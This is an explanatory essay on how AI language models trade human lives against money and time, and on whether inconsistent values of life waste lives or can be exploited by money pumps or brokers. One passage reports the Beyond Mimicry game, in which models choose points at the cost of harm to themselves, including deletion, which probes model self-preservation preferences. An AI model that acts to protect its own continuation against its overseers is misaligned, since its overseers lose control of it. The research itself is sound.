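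The rate for human life, measured against $1 million or $100 million, varied 1.89-fold. Trhlik and colleagues interpret this to mean that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double, which would be right if utility were proportional to money. If utility rises more slowly as the sum grows, as it does with the number of lives, the change in dollars is larger. For example, if $1 million has a utility of 3 and $100 million a utility of 4, with a logarithmic curve between them, a life with a utility of 3.5 is worth $10 million. Raising the life's utility to 4 increases its ratio to the utility of either sum by only 14%, but makes the life worth $100 million.

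Some of the variation is chance, because five noisy estimates would differ even if the underlying value were the same. Across all pairs of contexts, exchange rates typically shifted by a factor of 1.55, and the rate between life and money by a factor of about 1.4. The very large shifts at the 90th percentile may partly come from outcomes with utility close to zero, where a small change in utility greatly changes the ratio.

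A companion experiment by Trhlik and colleagues helps to separate the effect of context from noise. The models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced a significant difference in 37% of comparisons. Paraphrasing the question did so in 10%, and changing the setting that controls randomness did so in 5%, the rate expected by chance alone.

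The results also cast doubt on the idea that a plain question is neutral. Most earlier studies asked about lives without setting a writing task, but this format produced rankings that differed more from the rest than those from any other context except Reddit. Rankings from plain questions may therefore not hold in other contexts, and few people who rely on a model for a real decision will ask such a question.

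It is less clear that all of this counts as inconsistency. A model drafting a Reddit post may choose what a typical Reddit user would write, much as a speechwriter adapts to the speaker. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers about the user's expectations. A change in preferences would be an inconsistency within one system. Adapting to inferred expectations might be appropriate in a video script, but it would be worrying if a hospital's triage advice depended on whether staff asked for a memo or a chat message.

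### Whether a model has a switching point

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) used a game to test whether models have a switching point at all. A model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 would also harm the model itself, for example by reducing its computing power, restricting its capabilities or deleting it. In a sixth, choosing 2 would bring free time. The researchers varied the severity of the harm or the amount of free time from 0 to 10 and collected 50 answers at each level.

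Eight models and six versions made 48 combinations. Only five (10.4%) showed what Mikaelson and colleagues regard as coherent preferences. In one of these, the answers changed gradually as the stakes rose, and in the other four they switched at a threshold. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 8.3%, which counts only those four. The researchers found no trade-off at all in 26 combinations.

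Mazeika and colleagues asked in *Utility Engineering* whether a model's choices fit into one ranking, while Mikaelson and colleagues asked whether choices respond steadily to a quantity. A model can do the first without the second, so the two results contrast less sharply than they appear to. The game's instructions also made scoring points the goal, so a model that always chose 3 may have been following them. When the game threatened to restrict GPT-4o's capabilities, the share of its most common answer varied by 90 percentage points across the scale, but the strict criteria counted this as weak because the change was not steady. The experiment didn't involve human lives, so it can't show how rare a stable value of life would be.

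Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, used a method closer to those economists use to estimate the VSL. They took a published American survey in which households vote on whether to pay a tax for cleaner rivers and lakes, and asked six models to advise a household of four on how to vote. The tax ranged from $20 to $3,000 a year for five years. If a model weighs the benefit against the cost, the share of yes votes should fall as the tax rises.

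Some models had no switching point from yes to no within the range of prices tested, so their votes did not imply a value. In the first round, for a household with an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, including at $3,000. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that price. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, responded to price much more sensibly, and their yes votes at $3,000 fell to zero and 8% respectively. They also passed every other test of economic logic that the researchers could score, such as valuing a larger improvement at least as highly as a smaller one included in it.

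Claude Sonnet 5's values still averaged about four times those of the people in the original survey, and GPT-5.6 Terra's about six times. The models' values also rose faster with income. Their elasticity was between 1.0 and 2.2, while studies of people usually find an elasticity well below 1. At an elasticity of 2, a household with half the income would be assigned a quarter of the value. If the same pattern held for safety, a model that adjusted for income would widen the gap between rich and poor much more than people's own answers do.

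### Life stories and the missing VSL

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how a model trades money against length of life. The researchers wrote 28 short biographies and randomly varied details such as household income and age at death, which ranged from 60 to 90. About 2,900 Americans read pairs of these biographies and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers then told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American and gave it the same choices.

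Two people who read the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person slightly more often, about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. This is partly because people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the model.

Matching people's choices is easier than matching their exchange rates. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, the study's coefficients imply that it valued a longer life, relative to income, about 45% more than people did, though this difference could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it valued a longer life about 127% more than people did, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The model's exchange rate between money and years of life was therefore more than 50% higher when it reasoned first. Reasoning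 may bring exchange rates between lives of different nationalities closer to one, but here it moved the model further from the people it was imitating.

GPT-5.4's direct answers depended on which story came first. This effect was about five times as strong as it was in people, and in the opposite direction. The researchers randomised the order, so the effect shouldn't distort the averages, but anyone who relied on a single answer would be exposed to it.

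These results don't give a value of a statistical life (VSL), because the stories describe whole lives of known length rather than small changes in risk. The prompt also told GPT-5.4 to answer as an American, so the results show how well it imitates Americans, not what rate it would apply in other roles. No published study appears to have directly estimated a VSL for a current language model.

Such a study would be quite easy to run. Alexander and Kling's design would work if the household voted on a safety measure instead of cleaner water. Suppose that the measure lowers each member's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 a year, and that a model's votes switch from yes to no at a tax of $400 a year. For a household of four the VSL would be

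$400 ÷ (4 × 1/100,000) = $10 million.

The design also has a built-in check. Doubling the reduction in risk should roughly double the tax at which the votes switch. If the tax hardly moved, the VSL would depend on the size of the reduction the researcher chose.

### The price of an hour

Several studies have measured the value models place on an hour of a person's time, which matters for safety wherever people trade time against risk. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether a user should accept a payment for a one-hour delay to an appointment. It varied only the user's country, across 193 countries, and the payment, which rose from $1 to $25 to find where the answer switched. The table gives the averages over three wordings of the question.

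| Model | User in Africa | User in Europe | Europe ÷ Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.1 | $20.7 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.3 | $6.6 | 2.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.1 | $6.3 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.6 | $8.8 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.5 | $18.5 | 1.1 |

For a European user, the highest price is 3.3 times the lowest, and for an African user it is 15 times the lowest. Some of the true differences may be larger, because He and colleagues recorded any switching point below $1 as $1 and any above $25 as $25. Suppose a car's planning software used these prices to convert delay into money and assigned a fixed value to a life. In Europe, it would accept more than three times as much delay per death prevented with GLM-5.2's price as with Claude Haiku 4.5's.

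Average income explains more than 80% of the variation between countries for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Both models behave as if they followed the rule that analysts use to transfer a value of a statistical life from a rich country to a poor one, although He and colleagues never mentioned income in the question. Mistral Large 3 hardly distinguished between continents. A company that switched from one model to another could therefore change how it treats users in poor countries without deciding to.

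The wording of the question strongly affected some models' answers. Mistral Large 3's averages for the continents were between $9 and $18 with two of the wordings, but with the third it gave $25 for every country. The standard deviation of GPT-5.4 Mini's answers across wordings was about as large as their average. Answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 varied much less.

The method comes from *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which also covered other discomforts. On average, the models required about €4.60 for an hour's wait, €14.70 for an hour of hunger and €193 for pain at half the maximum level. Claude and GPT-4o required considerably more than Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek. In *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025), GPT-4o valued an hour of travel time at $7.92, within the range for people. A model whose average looks reasonable in one study may not look reasonable in another.

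### From answers to decisions

All of these experiments record models' stated choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the largest models could write freely, for example about which painting to save from a fire, they gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This extends the result from one-letter answers to sentences, but no one acted on either kind of answer. Alexander and Kling point out that economists can sometimes check what people say they would pay against what they do pay, whereas a model never pays. They leave the equivalent test, comparing a model's answers with its actions when it works as an agent, to future research.

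The fitted utilities may not matter much in many deployments. A model given an agency's guidance should use the agency's VSL, whatever it would answer in a forced choice. Users can also supply information. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studied models as travel assistants, and in one condition the model could see the user's past choices. The stated exchange rates matter more when nobody supplies a figure, as when Virginia's regulatory tool makes an "educated guess" or someone asks a chatbot whether a safer car is worth the extra money.

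The evidence is mixed on whether the choice of vendor or how the question is asked matters more. For the price of an hour, differences between models are mostly larger than the effect of wording, although GPT-5.4 Mini is a clear exception. For cleaner water, GPT-5.6 Terra's values averaged about one and a half times Claude Sonnet 5's. In an earlier round of the same study, letting a model reason before it named a maximum tax multiplied GPT-4o's answers by 2.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 2.8. For lives, models from different vendors gave quite different rates between racial groups, but changing a label within one model had a larger effect than any of those differences.

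For human lives, variation within a single model looks at least as large as variation between vendors. It is also better documented, because Trhlik and colleagues measured it systematically, while the comparison of vendors on lives rests mainly on one blogger's replication. Most of the studies also include only one or two models from each company, often of different sizes and ages. Alexander and Kling found that their models grouped by generation and size, not by developer. Some of what looks like a difference between Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore be a difference between a small model and a large one, and an organisation could encounter the same kind of difference by upgrading to its own vendor's next release.

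## Whether inconsistency costs lives

The most common objection to inconsistent values of life is that they waste lives, because the same money, divided differently, would prevent more deaths. This argument assumes that the safety budget is fixed, that preventing deaths is all that matters, that someone can move money between programmes, and that this person knows what saving one more life would cost in each. If all four assumptions hold, the conclusion follows by arithmetic. The third usually fails when AI systems have different owners, because nobody can move money between their programmes.

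### The equal-margin rule

Suppose that the last life a road programme saves costs $14 million and the last life a hospital programme saves costs $1 million. Moving $14 million from roads to hospitals would lose one life and save about fourteen. More generally, if the last life costs *c*<sub>1</sub> in one programme and *c*<sub>2</sub> in another, moving a small sum *d* from the first to the second changes the number of lives saved by

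*d*/*c*<sub>2</sub> − *d*/*c*<sub>1</sub>.

This is positive whenever *c*<sub>1</sub> is greater than *c*<sub>2</sub>. If *c*<sub>2</sub> is greater, moving money the other way helps. Only when the two costs are equal can no transfer save more lives. Since this holds for every pair of programmes, a budget saves the most lives when the last dollar saves equally many everywhere. (A programme whose very first life costs more than the common figure should get nothing.)

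An organisation that funds every measure whose cost per life saved is at or below its implied value of life pays about that value for the last life it saves. If two organisations have different values, moving money from the one with the higher value to the one with the lower value would therefore save more lives for the same total spending.

The number of lives lost to inconsistency depends on how quickly the cost of saving each additional life rises. Suppose that in both programmes the first life costs $100,000, the second $200,000, and so on. The road programme then saves 140 lives a year and the hospital programme 10, for $992.5 million in total. Because each patient costs more than the last, the first $14 million moved to hospitals saves nine more patients, rather than the fourteen it would save if each cost $1 million, as the tenth did. Dividing the whole budget equally would save 99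 people in each programme, 198 in total instead of 150.

Smaller gaps matter much less. With the same costs, two programmes that valued a life at the transport department's $14.2 million and EPA's $11.8 million would save 260 lives, while dividing their money in the best way would save 261. The waste grows roughly with the square of the gap. If real costs are at all like these, the present differences between American official figures waste very few lives, and the much larger differences between implied values are the ones to worry about.

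### The claim of 60,200 lives

In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham tried to measure this waste in the United States. They started from the 587 measures in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* and kept the 185 that had national estimates of yearly costs and effects. Experts then estimated what share of the target population received each measure.

Tengs described the results in a 1997 report for the NCPA, a free-market think tank. The 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same sum on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved about 1.23 million. Heinzerling quotes the famous version, that reallocation could save 60,200 more lives a year, or the same number for $31.1 billion less.

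One of the report's examples is screening newborns for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. About a fifth of Black newborns went unscreened, and reaching them would have cost about $45,000 a year and added 192 years of life. Taking that $45,000 from controls on radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants, which cost $5.4 million per life-year, would have lost about three days of life.

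The report also compares several rules for spending money, using ten measures on which Americans spent about $210 million a year.

| How the $210 million is spent | Life-years saved |
|---|---|
| As it was at the time | 7,645 |
| Measures that save the most life-years first | 8,357 |
| Measures with the lowest total cost first | 8,367 |
| Measures that affect the most people first | 8,999 |
| Measures with the lowest cost per life-year first | 9,325 |

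The best rule here gains 22%, far less than the doubling claimed for all 185 measures. But every rule in the table, including the crude ones, does better than actual practice.

The potential saving of $31.1 billion exceeds the $21.4 billion spent because costs are counted net of savings, and some measures save more money than they cost. When doctors advise pregnant smokers to quit, for example, the savings on later treatment exceed the cost of the doctors' time, yet experts estimated that only 80% of these women received the advice. A portfolio with enough such measures has a negative total cost, in this case about −$9.7 billion.

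These measures weaken the link between the study and inconsistent values of life. Disagreement about the value of life cannot explain why someone fails to adopt a measure that saves money. Doctors may be short of time, or the savings may go to somebody else. Giving every organisation the same value of life would not fix either problem, so some of the 60,200 lives would still be lost.

### Money that nobody was spending

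Heinzerling's main objection concerns the 90 environmental measures in the study, nearly half of the total. She found that EPA had put only 11 of them into force. It had rejected or never proposed most of the other 79, and a court had overturned its bans on 21 asbestos products. But Tengs told a Senate committee that the study treated only 20 of its 185 measures as completely unimplemented. The study must therefore have treated at least 59 of the 79 as at least partly implemented, and reallocated money that no regulation had required anyone to spend.

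As in the original list, some measures appear more than once, with controls on radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants appearing five times. Replacing an expensive estimate of a measure with a cheap estimate of the same measure produces no real savings. Of the 90 environmental measures, 81 came from two parts of the law that were no longer in use, because Congress had rewritten one in 1990 and EPA had not banned anything under the other since losing the asbestos case.

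The study also counted only years of human life, which left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems. It omitted deaths that analysts could not quantify, which for toxic substances often meant deaths from anything except cancer. Discounting at 5% a year reduced the benefits further. For a 35-year-old who would otherwise live to 77, the last year saved counted as about an eighth of a year.

Heinzerling also found that more than half of the gains came from medicine and only about 5% from the control of toxic substances. Reallocating money within EPA produced less than 2% of them. The cost-effective asbestos and benzene rules that EPA had not adopted would have saved 24 lives in total. The only large opportunity in this category was to reduce radon, a radioactive gas, in homes, typically by sealing basements. Yet Graham had told Congress that the existing pattern of spending amounted to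 "statistical murder", and had used the study to argue for changing federal regulation.

Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, stood by the claim that shifting money to more cost-effective measures would save more lives. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response*, goes through Tengs's detailed answers to criticism. On the money involved, Tengs said that, according to experts the team consulted, firms might have adopted some controls without regulation. Tengs also argued that leaving out benefits other than survival need not count against environmental measures, because medical and safety measures have such benefits too. Finally, Tengs denied that counting life-years discriminates against the old, because five extra years count the same at any age.

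Heinzerling was not persuaded. Tengs had not identified the controls that firms supposedly adopted voluntarily, or explained why the experts believed firms had done so, and it is hard to see why a company would choose to spend millions of dollars per life saved. Environmental rules also nearly always benefit ecosystems, which a motorcycle helmet law does not. People with only five years of life to gain are mostly old or sick.

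She is right about the money, but the error probably has little effect on the total. All 139 government regulations in the study cost $4.11 billion a year, according to the NCPA report's figures. Without that money, four fifths of the $21.4 billion would remain. The missing $4.11 billion would have paid for the least cost-effective measures in the ideal portfolio, at up to $600,000 per life-year. Even at $100,000 per life-year, losing it would remove about 41,000 life-years, or 6% of the claimed gain.

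The error weakens the case against regulators much more. Reallocating money among the 139 regulations alone would have added 117,000 life-years by the study's count. That is less than a fifth of the full gain, and it is the part that relies most on measures nobody had adopted. Tengs rejected the use of the work against regulators, telling the Senate that the papers were "simply not focussed on the EPA."

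The study supports the conclusion that Americans could probably have saved many more lives with the same resources, mainly through cheap medical care and accident prevention. The figure of 60,200 is too precise for a calculation that depends on unpublished expert guesses and counts some measures several times.

### Different owners, separate budgets

Even a perfect estimate would not show who could move the money. Graham wrote *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* after five years running the White House office that reviews regulations. In it, he discusses critics who raise this problem. One points out that chemical companies' spending on toxic waste clean-ups does not stop insurers from paying for more flu vaccination. Graham concedes that this may be accurate under current law.

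Suppose that a carmaker's software values a life at $14 million and a hospital's values it at $1 million. If the carmaker lowers its value to $1 million, it will drop the precautions that cost between $1 million and $14 million per life saved, and more people will die. The savings will go to the carmaker's customers or shareholders, not to the hospital. If the hospital instead raises its value to $14 million, more patients will survive, but the hospital will have to find the money for their treatment. Making the two values equal can therefore cause deaths or prevent them, depending on which value changes.

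The two budgets are weakly linked, because people with more money tend to live longer. Broughel and Viscusi estimate that regulatory costs of between $75.4 million and $123.2 million, in 2015 dollars, lead to one extra death. At that rate, returning $14 million to households would prevent less than a fifth of a death, which would not offset the extra death on the road. Earlier estimates, based directly on how death rates vary with income, ranged from $8 million to $26 million. At $8 million, the transfer would prevent nearly two deaths. Broughel and Viscusi consider these estimates too low, because poor health also reduces people's incomes, which makes money look more protective than it is.

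Families who buy cars also pay for health insurance, so in principle they could transfer money from one to the other by choosing a cheaper car and better medical cover. But they would need to know how much the car's software spends on safety at the margin, which carmakers do not publish, and what the insurer's software will not cover, which few patients could work out.

Some resources can't be moved from one use to another. When a driverless car waits ten seconds at a junction, it mostly uses up its passengers' time. Even a company that owned both the cars and the hospital couldn't turn those seconds into nursing care. If it found a large gap between the two values of life, changing the car's behaviour would still free mainly time and very little money.

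Whether a transfer helps also depends on how accurate the risk estimates are. EPA's decisions implied about $49 million per cancer case for asbestos and at most $100,000 for pesticide residues in food. At $100,000 per case, moving $49 million from asbestos to pesticides would prevent 490 cases and allow one additional asbestos case. If the official pesticide risks were a hundred times too high, the transfer would prevent about five cases. If they were a thousand times too high, it would prevent half a case and do more harm than good. Software that reallocates money automatically could not detect such an error from the official numbers alone.

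The assumption that the budget is fixed is also doubtful. Heinzerling asks why Tengs and Graham moved money only between programmes that save lives, when they could have taken it from tobacco subsidies or spending on leaf blowers. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible would cut life-saving programmes last. Even if the most expensive road safety measure is a poor use of money compared with a vaccine, it may be far better than many other things people buy.

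Graham proposes "risk trading" to create the missing link. A company could ask its regulator for permission to replace a required measure with another that saves more lives, subject to strict monitoring. Congress allowed something similar in 1996, when it let states tolerate some radon in drinking water in exchange for larger reductions of radon in indoor air. The EPA was slow to implement this. A regulatory budget, which caps the total costs that regulators may impose, would also force regulators to choose between risks.

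Risk trading could work for AI systems with different owners. A carmaker might pay for a hospital's emergency team instead of a very expensive safety feature. Someone would have to check that the hospital spent the money on extra care and would not have hired the team anyway. Critics cited by Graham warn that trading could become a cover for deregulation. It would also shift risk from patients to road users, who might reasonably object even if total deaths fell.

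### One owner, one budget

The efficiency argument is much stronger within a hospital group. Suppose two wards use the same warning software and share an emergency team that can answer a fixed number of calls. The first ward has a cut-off of 5% and the second 0.5%. With the earlier figures for hospital alarms, preventing a death at the margin takes 200 calls on the first ward and 2,000 on the second. If the team answered 2,000 fewer marginal calls from the second ward and 2,000 more from the first, one more patient would die on the second ward and up to ten more would live on the first. The gain would shrink as the team reached lower-risk patients on the first ward.

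All four premises nearly hold here. The team's time is limited and can be reallocated, the calls are meant to prevent deaths, and the hospital can estimate their effect from its own records. Unless there is a reason to treat the patients differently, this is an inconsistency within one actor, and more people die because of it.

Using the same cut-off everywhere may not solve the problem. The equal-margin rule requires the risk at the cut-off, multiplied by the share of deaths a call prevents, to be the same on both wards. If calls prevent one in five deaths on a surgical ward and one in ten on a medical ward, the surgical ward's cut-off should be half the medical ward's. A manager who set both to 5% for the sake of consistency would be treating a surgical patient's life as worth half as much as a medical patient's.

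An insurer also pays for many treatments from one pool of premiums. It could compare the cost per death prevented in its software for approving drugs and hospital stays, and move money to whichever prevents deaths at a lower cost. But sharing a budget does not guarantee this transfer, because the insurer may keep what it saves.

Governments have the largest common budgets, but much of the safety spending they influence comes from outside those budgets. According to Graham, private firms tend to spend far more on complying with regulations than governments spend on regulating. Congress could not simply redirect a chemical company's compliance costs to vaccination. Britain is a clearer case because taxes pay for both the health service and many road improvements. If both spent up to their official figures, moving £2 million from roads to health care would lose one life and save the equivalent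 of between 1.7 and 4.1. In practice, a road ministry short of money may leave unbuilt many schemes that would cost far less than £2 million per life. The gain from moving money to health care could then be smaller or even negative.

Automation could make such transfers easier. A hospital group can change the cut-offs on all its wards in an afternoon, whereas persuading hundreds of doctors to change their habits might take years. If the systems record how many alarms they raise and what happens to the patients, managers can also estimate marginal costs that nobody could see before.

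But automation can also preserve a bad allocation. The NCPA report found no relationship between how cost-effective a measure was and whether anyone had implemented it. A model trained on such a record to predict which measures officials adopt would give little weight to the cost per life. Software that adjusts each ward's alarm cut-off to the staff available may also hide understaffing, because the alarms will always match the ward's capacity and it will never appear overloaded.

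If one department buys software for emergency calls and another buys software for cancer screening, each system may use its own budget efficiently while the gap between their values of life stays the same. Automation therefore seems most likely to help where one owner controls several systems and their values of life are explicit parameters. It is more likely to preserve the existing allocation where the systems learned their values from past decisions or where each department tunes its own system.

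### Consistent and too low

A set of AI systems can satisfy the equal-margin rule and still let many people die. The road and hospital programmes above show the difference between the two kinds of loss.

| Value of life, roads | Value of life, hospitals | Lives saved | Cost | Most lives the same money could save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $14 million | $1 million | 150 | $993 million | 198 |
| $1 million | $1 million | 20 | $11 million | 20 |
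| $14 million | $14 million | 280 | $1,974 million | 280 |

If people would really pay $14 million to prevent a death, the inconsistent pair saves 130 fewer lives than it should. Dividing the same money better would save 48 of them, and saving the other 82 would take more money. If both programmes valued a life at $1 million, moving money between them would save no one, but they would save 260 fewer lives than they should. This arrangement saves the fewest people, but it would pass a check for consistency alone.

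The NCPA report similarly distinguishes ending waste, which means saving as many lives as possible with a given sum, from deciding how large that sum should be. Spending the full $21.4 billion well would have meant paying about $600,000 for the last life-year saved. Tengs suggested that between $100,000 and $600,000 per life-year might be reasonable, based on estimates at the time of $3 million to $7 million per life. At $100,000, Americans could have spent less than they did and still gained years of life.

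EPA's calculations leave out deaths from fine particles and ozone but include deaths from toxic chemicals in drinking water. This is inconsistent, and it also makes the calculations favour weaker rules for air pollution. Leaving out the water deaths as well would remove the inconsistency, but the calculations would then favour weaker rules for water too.

AI may lead more organisations to make the same error. If many hospitals buy the same warning software and accept a cut-off of 5%, they may all implicitly value a life at only about $100,000. When hospitals choose their cut-offs separately, some will set a lower one, and the difference in deaths may alert the others.

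Using the wrong value of life seldom changed the decision in the yes-or-no choices that Graham and Vaupel studied. It matters more in a system that can set a speed or a cut-off anywhere on a continuous scale, because every change in the value moves the setting.

When systems with separate owners value life differently, the inconsistency can still be a useful warning that at least one value is wrong. If the hospital and the carmaker serve similar people who face similar risks, $1 million and $14 million cannot both match what those people would pay for safety. The comparison does not show which value is wrong, and moving both to the average of $7.5 million could make both wrong. Evidence from wages or surveys is needed to estimate what those people would pay.

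## Whether inconsistency can be exploited

Exploitation requires that someone gains and that the principal, on whose behalf the system decides, loses by the principal's own standards. An organisation that divides its safety spending badly is not exploited if nobody profits from the mistake.

An outsider can easily misjudge what someone values and so see exploitation where there is none. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes a hypothetical airline that boasts of tricking a traveller into paying to fly out and then paying again to come home. The traveller is back at the starting point with less money, but wanted the trip. Similarly, a government that knowingly pays more to prevent a death from terrorism than a death on the road has not been cheated, even if an economist would have chosen differently.

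### Trading in circles

The standard example of exploitation is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent but together leave it with less and nothing in return. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a professor in 1955 who can have one of three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank lowers the pay by only $500, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay is large. The dean charges $20 for each swap, from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. The professor ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

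Some language models make circular choices about lives. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, using every pairing of 50 characters. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but also the old woman rather than the athlete.

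A model with a single ranking could produce a few such cycles by chance. But if its answers were one ranking plus independent noise, they would obey a simple rule. Whenever the model chooses *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* at least half the time,

P(*x* over *z*) ≥ the larger of P(*x* over *y*) and P(*y* over *z*).

The models broke this rule by more than noise could explain, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and the order of the options the same. This result qualifies the finding in *Utility Engineering* that cycles become rare as models grow, although the models Chawla and colleagues tested were fairly small.

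Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it draws each answer from one of several consistent rankings. A model that used the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times out of three. On the Moral Machine, a single ranking was enough to describe the answers of Google's Gemma 4 31B, while those of DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five and human answers needed about 2.6.

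A money pump works nearly as well on a model that behaves like a committee as on one with a circular preference. If the model accepts each swap two times out of three and refusals cost the exploiter nothing, completing a circle of three swaps takes four and a half offers on average instead of three. But Chawla and colleagues asked only hypothetical questions. Their models had nothing to trade and paid nothing, so the study shows a weakness that someone might exploit, not an actual loss.

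An agent that knows all the offers in advance can avoid the simple money pump. The professor would foresee that taking B leads to paying for A at the last step. The professor prefers C to A with a fee, and so would accept the first swap, refuse the second and keep C.

Gustafsson shows that the dean can get around this foresight by changing the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let the professor keep A for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer B, and if the professor refuses that too, the dean will offer C. The professor knows they would choose C over A at the last step, so the previous step is really a choice between B and C, and they would choose B. Refusing to pay at the start would therefore leave them with B. They prefer A, even with $20 less, so they pay to keep a contract they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

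Much safety software does not look ahead. A tool that approves treatments one request at a time evaluates each offer as if it were the last, so even the simple money pump would work on it if its preferences really are circular and somebody can trade with it.

### Whether every system needs a price

*Coherence arguments* go further than the money pump. According to these arguments, an agent must behave as if it puts consistent values on everything it cares about, or it will lose something for no reason. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) applies this to Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves a hundred, and a liver transplant for one child costs $1 million. If Robert cares only about the number of lives, and no single price per life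 fits his choices, the same money could have saved more people. This is the equal-margin rule again, apart from complications when some options are too large for the budget.

Robert may also value a child's life more than an old person's, but he still needs a steady rate of exchange between them. Yudkowsky explains this with apples and oranges, and the same example works with patients. Suppose Robert's plan would save eight old people and one child. He gives up the eight old people to save two more children, then gives up one child to save two old people, and another child to save three. The plan now saves five old people and one child. Three more old people will die because Robert counted a child as worth four old people in the first decision, two in the second and three in the third.

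Those deaths can occur without anyone profiting from them. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) calls a strategy dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The agent has been exploited only if someone else gains from its loss. Robert's plan is dominated, but it is merely wasteful unless a supplier or a rival hospital benefits from the changes.

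Thornley denies that any theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility (the probability-weighted value of the outcomes) or risk following a dominated strategy. Some of the theorems cited for this are not about dominated strategies. Others assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. An agent may instead have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. For example, someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar comes with the egg. If they had been exactly indifferent, they would have preferred the egg with the dollar.

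A hospital could have the same difficulty with money and lives. Suppose it has no preference between keeping $1 million and spending it on a place on a transplant programme, and would still have none if the sum were $100,000 higher or lower. A broker could sell it the place for $1 million, then buy the place back for $900,000. The hospital might accept both trades, since neither goes against its preferences, and end up $100,000 poorer.

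Thornley's remedy is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up $1 million for the place, the hospital would refuse to trade it for $900,000. This policy protects an agent against every money pump of this kind. It also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, under assumptions that include the agent knowing the offers in advance and having no circular preferences.

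One critic replied to Thornley by proving that if an agent names a price for every possible swap and nobody can exploit it through a series of trades, its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that having non-circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. By the end of the exchange, the two agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also concludes that coherence arguments are weaker than people working on AI safety have often assumed.

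*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) distinguishes between an agent whose preferences force it into a loss and one that might accept a loss, and proposes a rule for choosing that is meant to prevent both. The hospital is the second kind of agent, because its preferences never force it to take the $900,000, but nothing stops it from doing so unless it has a policy.

An organisation can therefore refuse to set a price on life without being open to a money pump, but it has to keep track of what it has given up. Software that keeps no record of earlier offers can't follow Thornley's policy.

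### The broker between two systems

A third party can profit from two systems that value life differently, even if each is perfectly consistent. Suppose that system A pays up to $14 million to remove one expected death from its account, while system B accepts one for $1 million. A broker who can move the risk from A's account to B's might charge A $12 million and pay B $2 million. By their own figures, A is $2 million better off and B is $1 million better off. The broker has made $10 million, although no death has been prevented. At the best possible prices, the broker would keep almost $13 million.

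If A and B belong to the same principal, for example as two departments of one company, the company has paid $12 million, received $2 million and carries the same risk as before. It has lost $10 million by its own standards. This is exploitation, even though neither department made a decision that was wrong by its own figures.

If A and B have different principals, neither has been exploited, because each made a trade it prefers. The losers may be the people who now bear the risk. If the expected death is spread over 100,000 people, the $2 million that B received comes to $20 each. If those people had understood the risk and agreed to take the $20, an economist would see an ordinary bargain. If B keeps the money and tells them nothing, they bear the risk and get nothing in return, while everyone else gains.

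Moving the risk can also increase it. Suppose the same hazard causes five expected deaths in B's account because more people live nearby. B would still take it for $5 million, and A would still pay up to $14 million to be rid of it, because A's figure applies only to deaths in A's account. All three can profit from the trade as long as the hazard causes fewer than 14 deaths for every one it caused before.

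With two separate systems, the broker can profit from each risk only once, because A would not take the risk back for less than $14 million and B would pay no more than $1 million to give it up. A single system whose value of life depends on the wording is easier to exploit. If one wording led it to pay $14 million to remove a risk and another led it to accept the same risk for $1million, the broker could repeat the trade indefinitely. Trhlik and colleagues measured how trade-offs between life and money shift with context, and most of the shifts were far smaller than this, but a money pump needs only a gap larger than the cost of trading.

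The broker's profit depends on three conditions: the risk can be moved, both systems act on their figures, and nobody compares the accounts.

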